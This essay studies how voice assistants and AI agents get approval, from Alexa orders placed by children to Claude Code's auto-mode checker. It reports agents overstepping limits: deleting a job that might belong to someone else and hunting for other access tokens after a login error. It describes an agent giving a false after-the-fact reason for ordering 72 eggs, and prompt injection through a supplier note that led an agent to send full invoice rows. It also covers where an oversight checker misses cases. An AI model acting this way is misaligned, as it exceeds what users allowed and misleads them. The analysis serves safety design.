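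None of these methods helps if people don't notice that they are in a conversation with the machine. Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a listener can be in: not noticing that someone spoke, noticing without hearing the words, hearing the words, and understanding them. The Portland couple appear to have been in the first state throughout. People talking to each other usually check that the listener is paying attention, for example by pausing until the listener looks at them. They want positive evidence of understanding, not just the absence of an objection. Alexa's software did require a positive answer, but it had no good way to tell whether anyone was paying attention.

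### An agent that checks its own interpretation

An AI agent can misread typed instructions, much as a voice assistant mishears spoken ones, and then act on the mistake. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's records of its coding agent, Claude Code. A user said "cancel my job", meaning a task running on a group of shared computers. The agent looked up the running jobs, chose the one with the closest name and tried to delete it, although it might have belonged to someone else.

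In Portland, the software probably got the contact's name wrong in much the same way, by choosing the nearest match from a list. Asking the agent to check its own work may not help much, because it would reread the same three words with the same assumption about their meaning. Alexa's later checks had the same weakness, since whatever caused the first error also affected them.

Asking the user is better, provided the question includes the agent's guess about what the user meant. A user who has a different job in mind will say yes to "Shall I cancel your job?" but can spot the mistake if the agent asks "Shall I cancel the sales report that Priya started at nine?"

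In auto mode, a separate AI model checks the agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic gives this checker the user's messages and the actions the agent is attempting, but removes the agent's own comments and the results of its searches. Otherwise the agent might write that the user had implicitly approved something, and the checker might treat that as real approval. In Anthropic's tests, including the comments and results made the checker worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

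Because of this separation, if the user never named a job, the checker can't distinguish a name the agent found in a search from one it invented. The separation also removes only some of the overlap between the two. Both are Anthropic models reading the same request, so they may misread an ambiguous sentence in the same way.

In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the checker had recognised the danger but mistook something the user had said earlier for permission. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes. That doesn't clearly authorise a force-push, which can overwrite the code's existing history. The checker could also treat approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. Anthropic tried to fix this by rewording the checker's instructions, but found no version that did more good than harm.

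The stray "right" in Portland is a simpler case of the same error. The couple may well have said the word, but not about sending a message. Similarly, a user who types "looks good" about a draft email may not have agreed to send it. Designers can reduce this risk by attaching each approval to one action, with its recipient and content, and cancelling the approval if either changes. The user then has to answer more questions, so this is easier to justify for sending an email than for saving a draft.

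An agent can also act without the user's consent when another agent gives it part of a task. The second agent's instructions appear where a user's request normally would, so everything it does can look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the checker at the handover, while it can still compare the delegated task with what the user asked for.

### Confirmation through a second channel

The most direct way to keep the same failure from affecting both a command and its confirmation is to ask for confirmation through a different channel. If Alexa had put the Portland request on a phone screen and waited for a tap, background talk could not have answered it, and the couple would not have needed to hear the speaker. If they had missed the notification, the message would have stayed unsent.

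In the earlier illustration, 1,350 conversations in a million end in a wrongly sent message after four spoken checks. A fifth spoken question that fails 30% of the time would reduce this to about 400. Using a phone prompt as the fifth check instead would reduce it to about 70, if people wrongly approve the prompt 5% of the time regardless of what the assistant has misheard.

A screen can also show more than a speaker can comfortably read out. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people tend to check understanding in larger pieces when they communicate in writing, because the words remain available. A phone could show the recipient's full name, the length of the recording and a transcript together. Anyone who saw a transcript about hardwood floors would know immediately something was wrong.

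The main drawback of requiring a tap on the phone to approve each message is inconvenience. Someone who asks Alexa to send a message while kneading dough would have to wash their hands, find the phone and unlock it. At ten seconds a message and ten messages a day, the extra step would take about ten hours a year. Some people use a voice assistant because they find screens difficult, and the step could make messaging unusable for them. In an emergency, delaying a message until someone approves it could do more harm than sending it to the wrong person.

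It therefore makes sense to save the second channel for unusual or doubtful cases. Alexa could require a tap for the first message to a contact, or when the wake word barely passed the detection threshold, and accept a spoken answer otherwise. The Portland case might have triggered either rule, though Amazon hasn't published the confidence scores or said whether the couple had messaged this contact before.

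A prompt on the user's phone, like an approval button, protects against an AI agent's mistakes only if the agent can't answer it. For example, an agent with access to the user's text messages could read a confirmation code sent by text.

Even a fully separate channel won't help if the question leaves out the important detail. Suppose a user with two contacts called Chris asks an agent to send Chris a contract, and the agent picks the wrong one. If the phone shows only "Send contract to Chris?", the user will probably tap yes. The prompt needs to show the surname or email address as well.

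## Children, guests and the question of who may approve

The couple in Portland never answered Alexa's questions. In the Dallas dollhouse case, a six-year-old girl probably did, but the money belonged to her parents.

### The Dallas order

Megan Neitzel's family got an Echo Dot for Christmas 2016 and put it in the kitchen. According to NBC DFW's *6-Year-Old Orders Dollhouse, Cookies on Amazon Echo*, her daughter Brooke was playing with it that night and asked Alexa for a dollhouse and some cookies. Neitzel tried to cancel the order as soon as she learned of it, but Amazon replied that it had already shipped. A KidKraft Sparkle Mansion dollhouse and four pounds of cookies soon arrived. NBC DFW reported that the dollhouse cost $150, while CNN (2017) put the price at about $170.

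Quartz's *Amazon’s Alexa heard her name* (2017) quotes Amazon as calling it "nearly impossible to voice shop by accident", because every order needs a spoken "yes". Quartz thought it unclear whether the child had given one. But Guthrie's *Dallas child orders a dollhouse and cookies via Alexa* quotes Brooke telling the local station WFAA that Alexa asked "Do you want this?" and that she "said 'Yes.'" A six-year-old's memory of a conversation, retold on camera after the adults had discussed it, is weak evidence by itself, but hers matches how the Echo worked and explains how the order went through.

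The wording of the request may also explain why Snopes couldn't reproduce the order. Its staff tested "get me a dollhouse", the wording CNN reported, but when Neitzel described the log to NBC DFW, the words were "order me a dollhouse". Only "order" had seemed to start a purchase on Snopes's devices. Snopes also found that Alexa asked for a separate confirmation for each item. If it did so on Christmas night, Brooke agreed twice, once to the dollhouse and once to the cookies.

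If she did, the confirmation worked as Amazon had designed it, because Alexa asked a question and the person it was talking to answered. But a spoken "yes" shows only that somebody agreed. It doesn't establish who that person is, which security engineers call authentication, or what that person may do, which they call authorisation.

Brooke also may not have fully understood what she was agreeing to. She said on television that Alexa "can order stuff", so she knew that asking for a dollhouse might get her one. But according to CNN, she also told Alexa "I love you so much!", and a child that age may have little idea that saying "yes" to it charges somebody's card.

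### Other children's orders

Similar orders have continued since. Good Morning America interviewed a mother whose four-year-old had ordered dozens of items through Alexa. The items were already on their way when she found out, and they arrived the next day. Top Ten Reviews describes a Michigan mother who found at least $400 worth of toys at her door and assumed a generous relative had sent them, until her children, aged four and six, confessed.

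The largest of these orders came from a five-year-old who asked for almost $1,000 worth of toys, according to Movieguide's *Dad Warns About Alexa After Son Buys $1,000 in Toys*. The father later listened to the recordings in his Amazon app and found that the conversation had lasted nearly two hours. The boy had also asked Alexa to add 45 walkie-talkies to the cart, though not to buy them. A shop assistant would have looked for a parent much sooner, and Alexa could have treated a long run of toy orders as a reason to contact the account holder.

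A more recent case involved Alexa+, Amazon's newer version of the assistant, which uses generative AI. In Tom's Guide's *My kids bought 'Extreme Fart Extension' for Alexa+*, a journalist working at home on Black Friday heard Alexa announce that her children had ordered a pack of sound effects. Within seconds, the sounds were playing in nearly every room. In an Upworthy story, another mother didn't believe her daughter's confession that she had ordered something until she saw the order emails, but she canceled in time.

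Newspapers and websites pick up these stories because the purchases are funny or expensive. Small orders that parents cancel are unlikely to be reported, so the stories don't show how often children buy things by voice. They are more useful for showing how late parents find out. In several, the parent learned of the purchase only after the goods had shipped, when the remaining remedy was to return them.

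### What parents can switch on

Neitzel told NBC DFW that she hadn't had a chance to set the parental controls before Christmas night. Setting them later took her "about five seconds", according to Guthrie. But Neitzel had no particular reason to do it until something went wrong. On a new Google Home, by contrast, voice ordering was off until the owner turned it on, according to a 2017 Mashable article in the AI Incident Database.

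Neitzel chose the four-digit code, which Amazon's *Require a Voice Code for Purchases with Alexa* presents as a way to confirm purchases or prevent accidental orders. A parent who orders twice a week says the code aloud about 100 times a year, so children have plenty of chances to overhear it. A child who learns it can then place orders that look just like the parent's in Amazon's records.

A voice profile is harder to borrow, because Alexa learns what a person sounds like and the owner can restrict purchases to "only recognized voices". But Amazon's *Manage an Alexa Voice ID for Purchases with Alexa* lists exceptions for digital purchases such as Kindle books, Audible and Prime Video, for Alexa skills (add-on programs for the assistant), and for transactions through Amazon Pay. The sound effects in the Tom's Guide story came from the skills store, so this setting probably wouldn't have blocked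 them. Digital purchases are also the hardest to catch in time, because they arrive immediately and a parent has no delivery period in which to cancel.

Amazon also has a children's mode, once called FreeTime and now Amazon Kids. Turning it on for an Echo automatically disables all voice purchasing on that device, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted in FreeLists' *Fire tablet* (2019). This prevents voice purchases through a speaker in a child's bedroom, but the child can still use a speaker in the next room. The Neitzels' speaker was in the kitchen, where adults used it too. Most parents would probably not accept the mode on a shared device, because it also filters music and restricts calls.

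Turning off voice purchasing is the only one of these controls that doesn't depend on recognising anybody. Tom's Guide recommends it for families with young children, who can still shop by phone or browser. Most households would lose little, since leaked figures suggest that very few Alexa owners bought anything by voice. That is also a good reason for Amazon to have made "off" the default. The few customers who wanted voice ordering could have turned it on, and Amazon could have asked them then who in the household was allowed to buy.

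### How well software recognises a child

Amazon hasn't published error rates for its voice profiles, but university researchers have measured how accurately similar systems recognize children's voices. These systems compare two recordings and decide whether the same person is speaking. Researchers usually set the threshold for a match so that the system rejects the same percentage of genuine matches as it accepts of false ones. They report that percentage as the equal error rate, which would be 50% for random guessing.

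In *An Age-Agnostic System for Robust Speaker Verification*, Zheng, Shetty and colleagues (2025) tested a widely used type of speaker verification system on recordings of American schoolchildren and on adult speech from YouTube. They started with a version trained only on adults, tuned a copy of it on children's speech, and then built a combined system that estimates whether the speaker is a child or an adult and weights the two versions accordingly.

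| System | Kindergarten | Grade 10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on adults | 30.65% | 6.15% | 0.80% |
| Tuned on children | 8.90% | 3.20% | 7.01% |
| Combined | 8.90% | 4.00% | 1.89% |

The adult system was nearly 40 times worse on kindergartners than on adults. Tuning greatly improved its results on children but made it almost nine times worse on adults. The combined version recovered most of that loss, but it would still confuse two five-year-olds in about one comparison in 11.

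Children's voices also change quickly. *Enhancing Age-Related Robustness in Children Speaker Verification* (Shetty, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a system could recognise the same eight children in recordings from first grade to fourth. The basic system's equal error rate was between 15.5% and 22.5% when both recordings came from the same grade, and between 23.4% and 40.3% when they were one to three years apart. The team's improvements reduced these errors by about a fifth on average for a one-year gap, but only 6% for a three-year gap. Eight children are too few for exact figures, and short clips made the task harder, but a voice profile recorded at six is likely to be unreliable by eight.

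These numbers matter most to a family that wants to let a ten-year-old buy something but not a younger sibling. The Dallas problem is easier, because the software only has to detect that a child is talking. The part of Zheng and colleagues' system that separates children from adults correctly classified 99.6% of the children's clips and 95% of the adults'. An assistant with that accuracy could stop nearly every young child's order and challenge a parent on about one order in 20, perhaps by asking for confirmation on a phone.

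The software would probably do worse in real kitchens. The children's clips came from one collection of scripted speech and the adults' from another, so it may partly have learned to tell the collections apart. After training on equal numbers of clips from each, it mistook more than half of the adults for children. Sorting speakers by age also doesn't identify adult guests. To do that, the assistant has to recognise individual voices, which works much better for adults than for children, at least with recordings like those in the test.

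### One password, many purchases

This problem is best documented on phones and tablets. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought cases against Apple, Google and Amazon for billing parents for in-app purchases their children had made. An in-app purchase is a payment inside an app, often for virtual coins or other items in a game. The cases rest on internal emails, billing records and thousands of complaints, a far better record than exists for voice orders.

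Amazon introduced in-app charges in November 2011 without asking for a password. By December, an employee was describing the result as a "near house on fire," according to the FTC's (2014) complaint. The games were also confusing. In *Ice Age Village*, children could spend pretend coins on one screen and buy more with real money on a similar-looking one, where the largest purchase cost $99.99.

In March 2012 Amazon began requiring a password for single charges over $20. A child could still make any number of smaller purchases without one, so five purchases of $19.99 needed no password even though they cost about as much as one of $99.99, which did. An employee noted at the time that parents were more likely to be upset about a $99 purchase than a $20 one, which is true of single purchases but ignores the total parents pay when a child makes several.

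Amazon's rules became more complicated in 2013. According to Kelley Drye's *Federal Court Finds Amazon Liable for Kids’ In-App Purchases* (2016), Amazon then asked for a password if a charge was over $20, if it came within five minutes of another, or if the parent had turned on parental controls. Once the parent had typed the password, further purchases often went through without one for up to an hour, which Amazon didn't mention in the prompt.

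Apple and Google also stored a parent's password for a period after it was entered. Apple's period was 15 minutes, according to the FTC's complaint. A child who bought something every minute at Apple's top price of $99.99 could spend about $1,500 before it ended. One parent reported $2,600 in charges from the game *Tap Pet Hotel*, according to the FTC's announcement of the Apple settlement. In its case against Google, the FTC (2014) said the password box contained no information about the charge. Google employees called the resulting refund requests "friendly fraud" and "family fraud".

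| Company | When it asked for a password | How long one password could last | Refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Sometimes | 15 minutes | At least $32.5 million |
| Google | Not at first, then from mid to late 2012 | 30 minutes | At least $19 million |
| Amazon | Not at first, then over $20, then under changing rules | 15 minutes to an hour | More than $70 million in charges potentially eligible |

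In eWeek's *Apple to Pay $32.5M for Kids' In-App Shopping Sprees*, two commissioners explain that the FTC objected to Apple's failure to tell parents about the 15-minute period, not to the period itself. A parent who typed a password to buy one item had agreed only to that item, but the software treated the password as approval for anything the child bought in the next 15 minutes. The settlements with Apple and Google therefore required the companies to get informed consent before each charge and to let customers withdraw any consent they had given for future charges.

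Apple and Google settled, so no court tested the FTC's claims against them. Amazon fought its case and lost in April 2016, when Judge John Coughenour found that it had billed customers unfairly. Carrier Management (2016) reported that he pointed to millions of dollars in charges "without a mechanism for consent".

The FTC quotes Amazon's arguments from the ruling, and designers of AI agents could easily make the same ones today. Amazon said its customers weren't harmed because it gave refunds generously. The judge replied that many customers had probably never noticed the charges, and that the time others spent getting their money back was a harm. Amazon also argued that customers prefer a smooth experience without interruptions. The judge found that one clear request at the start could be smoother than Amazon's "somewhat unpredictable" password prompts.

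The FTC wanted Amazon to pay $26.5 million, but the judge rejected that as excessive, according to *Judge: Amazon to reimburse customers for in-app buys by kids* (2016). He told Amazon to notify the affected customers instead. By then all three companies required a password for in-app purchases unless the customer had opted out. Amazon opened its refund programme in May 2017. The FTC (2017) said that more than $70 million in charges might be eligible, but parents still had to apply, so Amazon could end up repaying less.

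The game company Epic agreed to pay $245 million over unwanted purchases in *Fortnite*. According to the FTC, children could buy things in the game without a parent's consent, and a single button press could trigger a charge. In June 2026, Stomp's *Apple user shocked by $938.48 charges for in-app Roblox purchases* (2026) described a mother in Singapore whose child had made the purchases on her iPhone. Apple twice refused her a refund.

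### Whose instructions an agent is following

An AI agent can usually identify the signed-in account, but not the person typing. If a parent leaves a laptop open, a child's request reaches the agent with the parent's name, card and email attached. Phones have the same weakness, as the Singapore case shows. An approval request on the owner's phone would have been useless if the child was already holding it. Purchase prompts should therefore require a fingerprint, face scan or password at the moment of approval, and each approval should cover only the purchase on the screen.

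An agent may also need approval before it reveals private information. In Tom's Guide's *How Alexa+ accidentally ruined my kid’s birthday*, a ten-year-old asked Alexa+ to show recent orders, and it displayed and read out all the presents his mother had bought him. He wasn't buying anything, so a check on purchases would not have helped. An agent with access to the family's email could do more damage, for example by summarising a doctor's letter for whoever asked.

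A household agent could separate asking from approving. Anyone, including children and guests, could add things to the cart, but only the person who pays could check out. The five-year-old's 45 walkie-talkies would stay in the cart until his father deleted them. This staging would also let a parent review ten requests at once instead of answering ten questions. It wouldn't work as well for messages or other tasks that can't wait until evening.

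An AI agent, like a child who has overheard the four-digit code, may have a password without having permission to use it. Anthropic describes a case in which its coding agent, Claude Code, met a login error during a task and began searching the computer for other access tokens, which are passwords that programs use. Whoever put those tokens there might have intended them for a different job. Anthropic designed its auto mode checker to block this kind of search.

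Users of coding agents can also create their own version of the 15-minute password. In Claude Code, they can tell the agent never to ask again about a certain type of command. Turning on auto mode cancels the broadest of these permissions, such as unrestricted use of the command line, because they would let the most dangerous commands bypass the checker. Narrow ones, such as permission to run a tool that tidies up code, stay in force. Limiting a standing permission by what it allows is probably safer than limiting it by time alone, since an agent can do a lot in 15 minutes.

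Authority becomes harder to trace when one agent passes work to another, because the instruction then looks like the user's own. Suppose the agent organising the $100 birthday party starts a second agent (a subagent) and tells it to buy a dollhouse for up to $170. A checker that watched only the subagent would find nothing wrong, because the subagent did as it was instructed.

Claude Code, which writes software, also delegates work in this way, and Anthropic checks the handover at both ends. In the party example, the first check, before the subagent starts, could block the handover because the parent had set a limit of $100 and never mentioned a dollhouse. This check treats anything the agent decided for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

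The second check happens when the subagent reports back. A subagent with a legitimate task may have read a malicious web page and started following its instructions, so the checker reviews everything the subagent did. At this stage the checker can only add a warning to the results for the first agent to read. The warning may stop the first agent from acting on bad information, but it doesn't reverse anything the subagent has already done. Auto mode therefore also checks each of the subagent's riskier actions while the subagent is working.

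When an agent hands work to subagents, it should divide its spending limit among them. If the party agent instead tells three subagents to stay under $100 each, all three can obey and the parent can still pay nearly $300. Amazon's $20 rule had the same flaw, since it limited each purchase but not the total. The party agent could give $40 to the subagent buying the cake and $30 to each of the others, and software outside the agents should enforce the total.

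Anthropic's checks rely on seeing both the user's request and the subagent's actions, which is possible because both agents run inside the same product. When a customer's agent orders through a shop's own agent, no single system oversees both. The shop would need a reliable record of what the customer approved, including the item, the highest price and an expiry time, and the customer's agent shouldn't be able to alter it. Such a record would have revealed the $170 dollhouse, but it would have shown that Brooke was the one approving it only if the software that created the record had also checked who was speaking.

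## How people respond to approval requests

An approval request can reach the right person, on their own phone, and still fail because they tap yes without reading it. RoomLine's callers rejected about 90% of the mistakes the system explicitly asked them about. In August 2026, Anthropic reported a catch rate of 13.6% for people reviewing a coding agent's commands. The callers had an easier job, since each question was about one detail they had just given, such as a time. The reviewers had to work out what a line of code would do, often after approving dozens of harmless ones. So part of the gap probably comes from how many requests people get, and part from how much information each request contains.

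### One dangerous command among routine ones

The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

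Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused. Auto mode's checker, a separate AI model that reviews actions in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reported how often the testers and the checker disagreed, and the other figures in this table come from subtraction.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
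| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Having a person review the 116 commands that the checker allowed would have stopped only six of them. If people and software had failed independently, the testers would have caught about 16, so adding human review helped less than the two catch rates suggest.

The testers also got worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation, but the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest, and Anthropic doesn't say in its article whether it chose the moment of the swap at random. About five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on, so fatigue can't explain most of the failures.

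There is good reason to doubt that the 13.6% figure applies to developers at work. The testers were not protecting their own projects, and they may reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do much damage. Being watched could have made them more careful, but probably not by enough to offset this. Developers with their own files at stake would presumably refuse more often, but they would need to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands to match the checker.

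Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It sells Claude Code, and it published the study a week before making auto mode the default on most plans. It had been more cautious in March, when the checker missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic wrote then that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for people who carefully review every action. In the August article, it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

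In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But Willison pointed out that the checker still let 11% of the commands through, and wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm, counting it as serious if it was on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions by hand, which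 alone could produce a difference this large.

### What a 97% approval rate means

In manual mode, Claude Code asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users approve 97% of these prompts. Anthropic suggests that many users are clicking by reflex, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands.

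The approval rate can't show which explanation is right. Suppose users ought to refuse 3% of an agent's requests. A perfectly careful user would approve 97%, but so would someone who refused 3% at random and caught only 3% of the bad requests.

Claude Code can describe what it intends to do before it starts, and users reject 39% of these plans, so they are willing to say no when they have something readable to judge. But a user may reject a plan for being clumsy or incomplete, and a plan contains much more to disagree with than a single command does. The 39% doesn't mean that users should reject commands at the same rate.

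Users' settings are better evidence of annoyance, because changing them takes some effort. By June 2026, half of active Claude Code command-line users had written a rule that lets some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. About 62% had either used the mode that skips all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with prompts off.

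*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. An agent that learned from its user's past answers could mistake approvals given while tired for permission to stop asking.

Some users seem to supervise agents instead of approving each step. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic analysis of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer steps but interrupted the agent more often. Supervision suits a long coding task, where users can see over several minutes where the agent is heading, but it does little to stop a mistaken payment or email, which goes through before anyone can interrupt.

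### Older research on ignored warnings

Security researchers studied the same behaviour long before coding agents existed. They call it habituation, which means people respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequences.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main results. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people accept consent dialogs more or less automatically when the dialogs look like familiar boilerplate. In 2012, Felt and colleagues found that few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions an app requested at installation. But in a large 2013 field study of browser warnings, Akhawe and Felt found that a warning's effectiveness depended strongly on its design.

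People who get too many prompts may also grant more permissions than they need to. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) cites research showing that overwhelmed users tend to do this. Four of the five commercial agents that Michael and Roesner examined in mid-2026 relied on frequent prompts at least some of the time.

Laziness only partly explains why people ignore prompts. If one request in a thousand is dangerous and reading a request properly takes 20 seconds, a user has to read for more than five and a half hours to find the dangerous one. Most people would stop long before that, and they would almost always be right to assume that the next request was harmless.

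### Whether asking less often is enough

If too many requests wear people out, an agent could ask only about the actions that matter. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who did not work in software. Each person supervised a simulated assistant through the same day of email, travel and errands. Eleven of the assistant's 18 actions were necessary for the tasks the user had set. The other seven went beyond those tasks, for example by adding $12 of travel insurance or reading private messages.

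The first group had to decide whether to approve each of the 18 actions, and approved 40% of the unrequested ones. For the second group, an AI model handled eight actions and left ten for the user, including all seven unrequested ones. This group approved 46% of the unrequested actions. The difference may be due to chance, since one group had 34 people and the other 44, but there is no sign that the shorter list made people more careful. Eighteen requests may be too few to tire anyone, as the testers in Anthropic's study were at their worst after 50.

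A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw. That figure leaves out actions blocked by a "never" rule, which would push it up. With those included, 60% of the unrequested actions went ahead. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited part of this group later, without random assignment, so the result needs repeating.

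Not every approval in this study was a mistake. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many would probably have found helpful. Only seven let it announce publicly that they were travelling, so people in the group were clearly reading the requests and distinguishing between them.

Yan's first group did better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 60% of the unrequested actions even though these were much milder than a clearly dangerous command. They took about eight seconds per approval request. One likely reason they did better is that every request described the action in ordinary language and named the amount, recipient or data involved. The sessions were also short, and more than a third of the approval requests involved unrequested actions, so people had more reason to stay alert than they would with a real assistant.

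### What a spoken question leaves out

A smart speaker can convey very few such details. In the toothpaste example, Alexa gave the total of $5.99 but not the tube size, the number of tubes or the seller.

A fuller question might be: "Six tubes of mint toothpaste, 100 millilitres each, from a seller called Brightside, for $23.94, arriving Thursday and then every two months at the same price until you cancel. Should I order it?" That takes about 15 seconds to say. The listener has to remember a price from the middle of the sentence, and can't look back at it or compare it with another brand's. Few people would put up with a question this long every time they ran out of toothpaste.

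Any detail that the voice assistant leaves out can matter. A price of $23.94 sounds expensive for toothpaste if the listener doesn't know that it buys six tubes, and $5.99 can sound reasonable if the listener doesn't know that the tube is very small. In Dallas, Brooke Neitzel asked for "some cookies" and received four pounds of them. When many companies sell the same product on a site, the choice of seller may determine its quality and how easily the customer can return it.

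Renewal is probably the worst detail to omit, because one "yes" then covers a series of payments. A monthly delivery at $5.99 costs about $72 a year. Someone who says yes after hearing only "$5.99, should I order it?" has agreed to the first payment without knowing about the other eleven.

### Seventy-two eggs

A screen can show all of this at once, but the shopper still has to notice it. In *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, Landymore (2026) reported in November that Matt Smith, an investor, had received 72 eggs after giving an AI agent a photo of a shopping list. According to the agent, it had put four cartons of 18 eggs "in the cart you checked out".

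If that is right, Smith gave the order its final approval. The agent's account is unreliable, though. It first suggested that it had misread the line for eggs in the photo. When Smith replied that the list had no such line, it said it had added them "without any reason". The story also comes from screenshots that Smith posted online, and nobody appears to have checked the shop's records.

Assuming Smith did check out, the cart probably listed the eggs and their quantity, as most online carts do. But a "4" beside a carton of eggs looks ordinary in a grocery order, and the shopper has to multiply it by 18 to get the number of eggs. The cart also probably didn't distinguish the items on Smith's list from the one the agent had added. To find the eggs, Smith would have had to compare every line with the original list, which is much of the work the agent was supposed to save.

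People may not realise they have skipped this kind of check. In preliminary research with 12 people, *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) found that users could describe paying less attention to an AI system's work but often didn't notice when they were doing it. For example, a shopper who scrolls through a cart without checking it and presses "buy" will probably remember having looked.

*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found a related problem among people supervising agents on websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms or misleading defaults. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asked for confirmation before placing an order but not when choosing among several acceptable products. This frustrated participants, who were asked for approval only after the agent had made the choice they cared about. Even so, in 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the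 manipulative design when they were overseeing an agent, mostly because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected.

The agent told Smith that it could find no note about why it had chosen four cartons. A model that looks for a reason afterwards can easily produce a plausible but false one, as the theory about the misread line shows. A practical fix would therefore need software to record where each item came from when the agent adds it. The cart could then have marked the eggs as the agent's own addition.

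### Approving commands that few people can read

Approval requests from coding agents can give people very poor information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 of coding agents misusing access to files. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm. The rest described either demonstrations of possible attacks or weaknesses that nobody had yet shown to cause damage.

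User approval was a factor in 105 of the 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the approval prompt didn't give the user enough information to judge the request. A few reports involved both.

The 80 reports don't prove that automatic approval is more dangerous than answering prompts. More than half of Claude Code's users have turned off at least some of its prompts at some point, so automatic approval would appear in many reports even if it made no difference. The collection also depends on who chose to complain, and 205 of the reports came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. It is also unclear whether a prompt would have prevented the harm in those 80 cases. If people caught problems at the same rate as Anthropic's testers, they would have stopped about 11 of them.

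The 31 uninformative prompts are a different kind of failure, because a user could read every word and still not know what would happen. In one, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py". This is a common way to install software, but it runs whatever code is in the file, which the prompt didn't show.

Approval prompts can also make a trivial change hard to recognize by presenting it as code. Zhong and colleagues asked OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. Codex asked permission to run a chain of commands that checked whether the file existed, made the change and searched the file afterwards. It also offered not to ask again about the editing command. A user who accepted would have approved later edits with that command too, based on one harmless example. The request would have been far easier to judge if Codex had written "Change one word in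 the file foo."

Some coding agents prompt developers much more often than others. Zhong and colleagues gave several agents the same 112 simple file tasks and chose "don't ask again" whenever they could. Codex needed an average of 0.4 approvals or other responses per task, Claude Code 0.9 and Google's Gemini CLI 2.2. Even at Codex's rate, a developer who runs many tasks in a day would have to respond many times.

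### How much better information helps

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information leads to better decisions. They gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each from an agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it asks to send. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file has an ordinary name, so the request looks fine unless the reviewer knows how the agent made the file.

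Each group of 20 people saw a different version of the requests.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
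| The same facts, with the combined effect stated in a sentence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the invoice example, the reviewer learned from the last version that the agent had built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass it to the auditor. That version didn't state that this broke the user's rule, but the rule appeared in the user's own words at the top of the same screen.

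Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but with 20 people in each group, the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Stating the combined effect made no difference when the danger depended on a chain of earlier steps, where both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests. People given more information also turned down slightly more safe requests, so some of the improvement may be general caution. Half of the requests were unsafe, which no real user would face. People would almost certainly catch a smaller share of unsafe requests if they saw only one a week.

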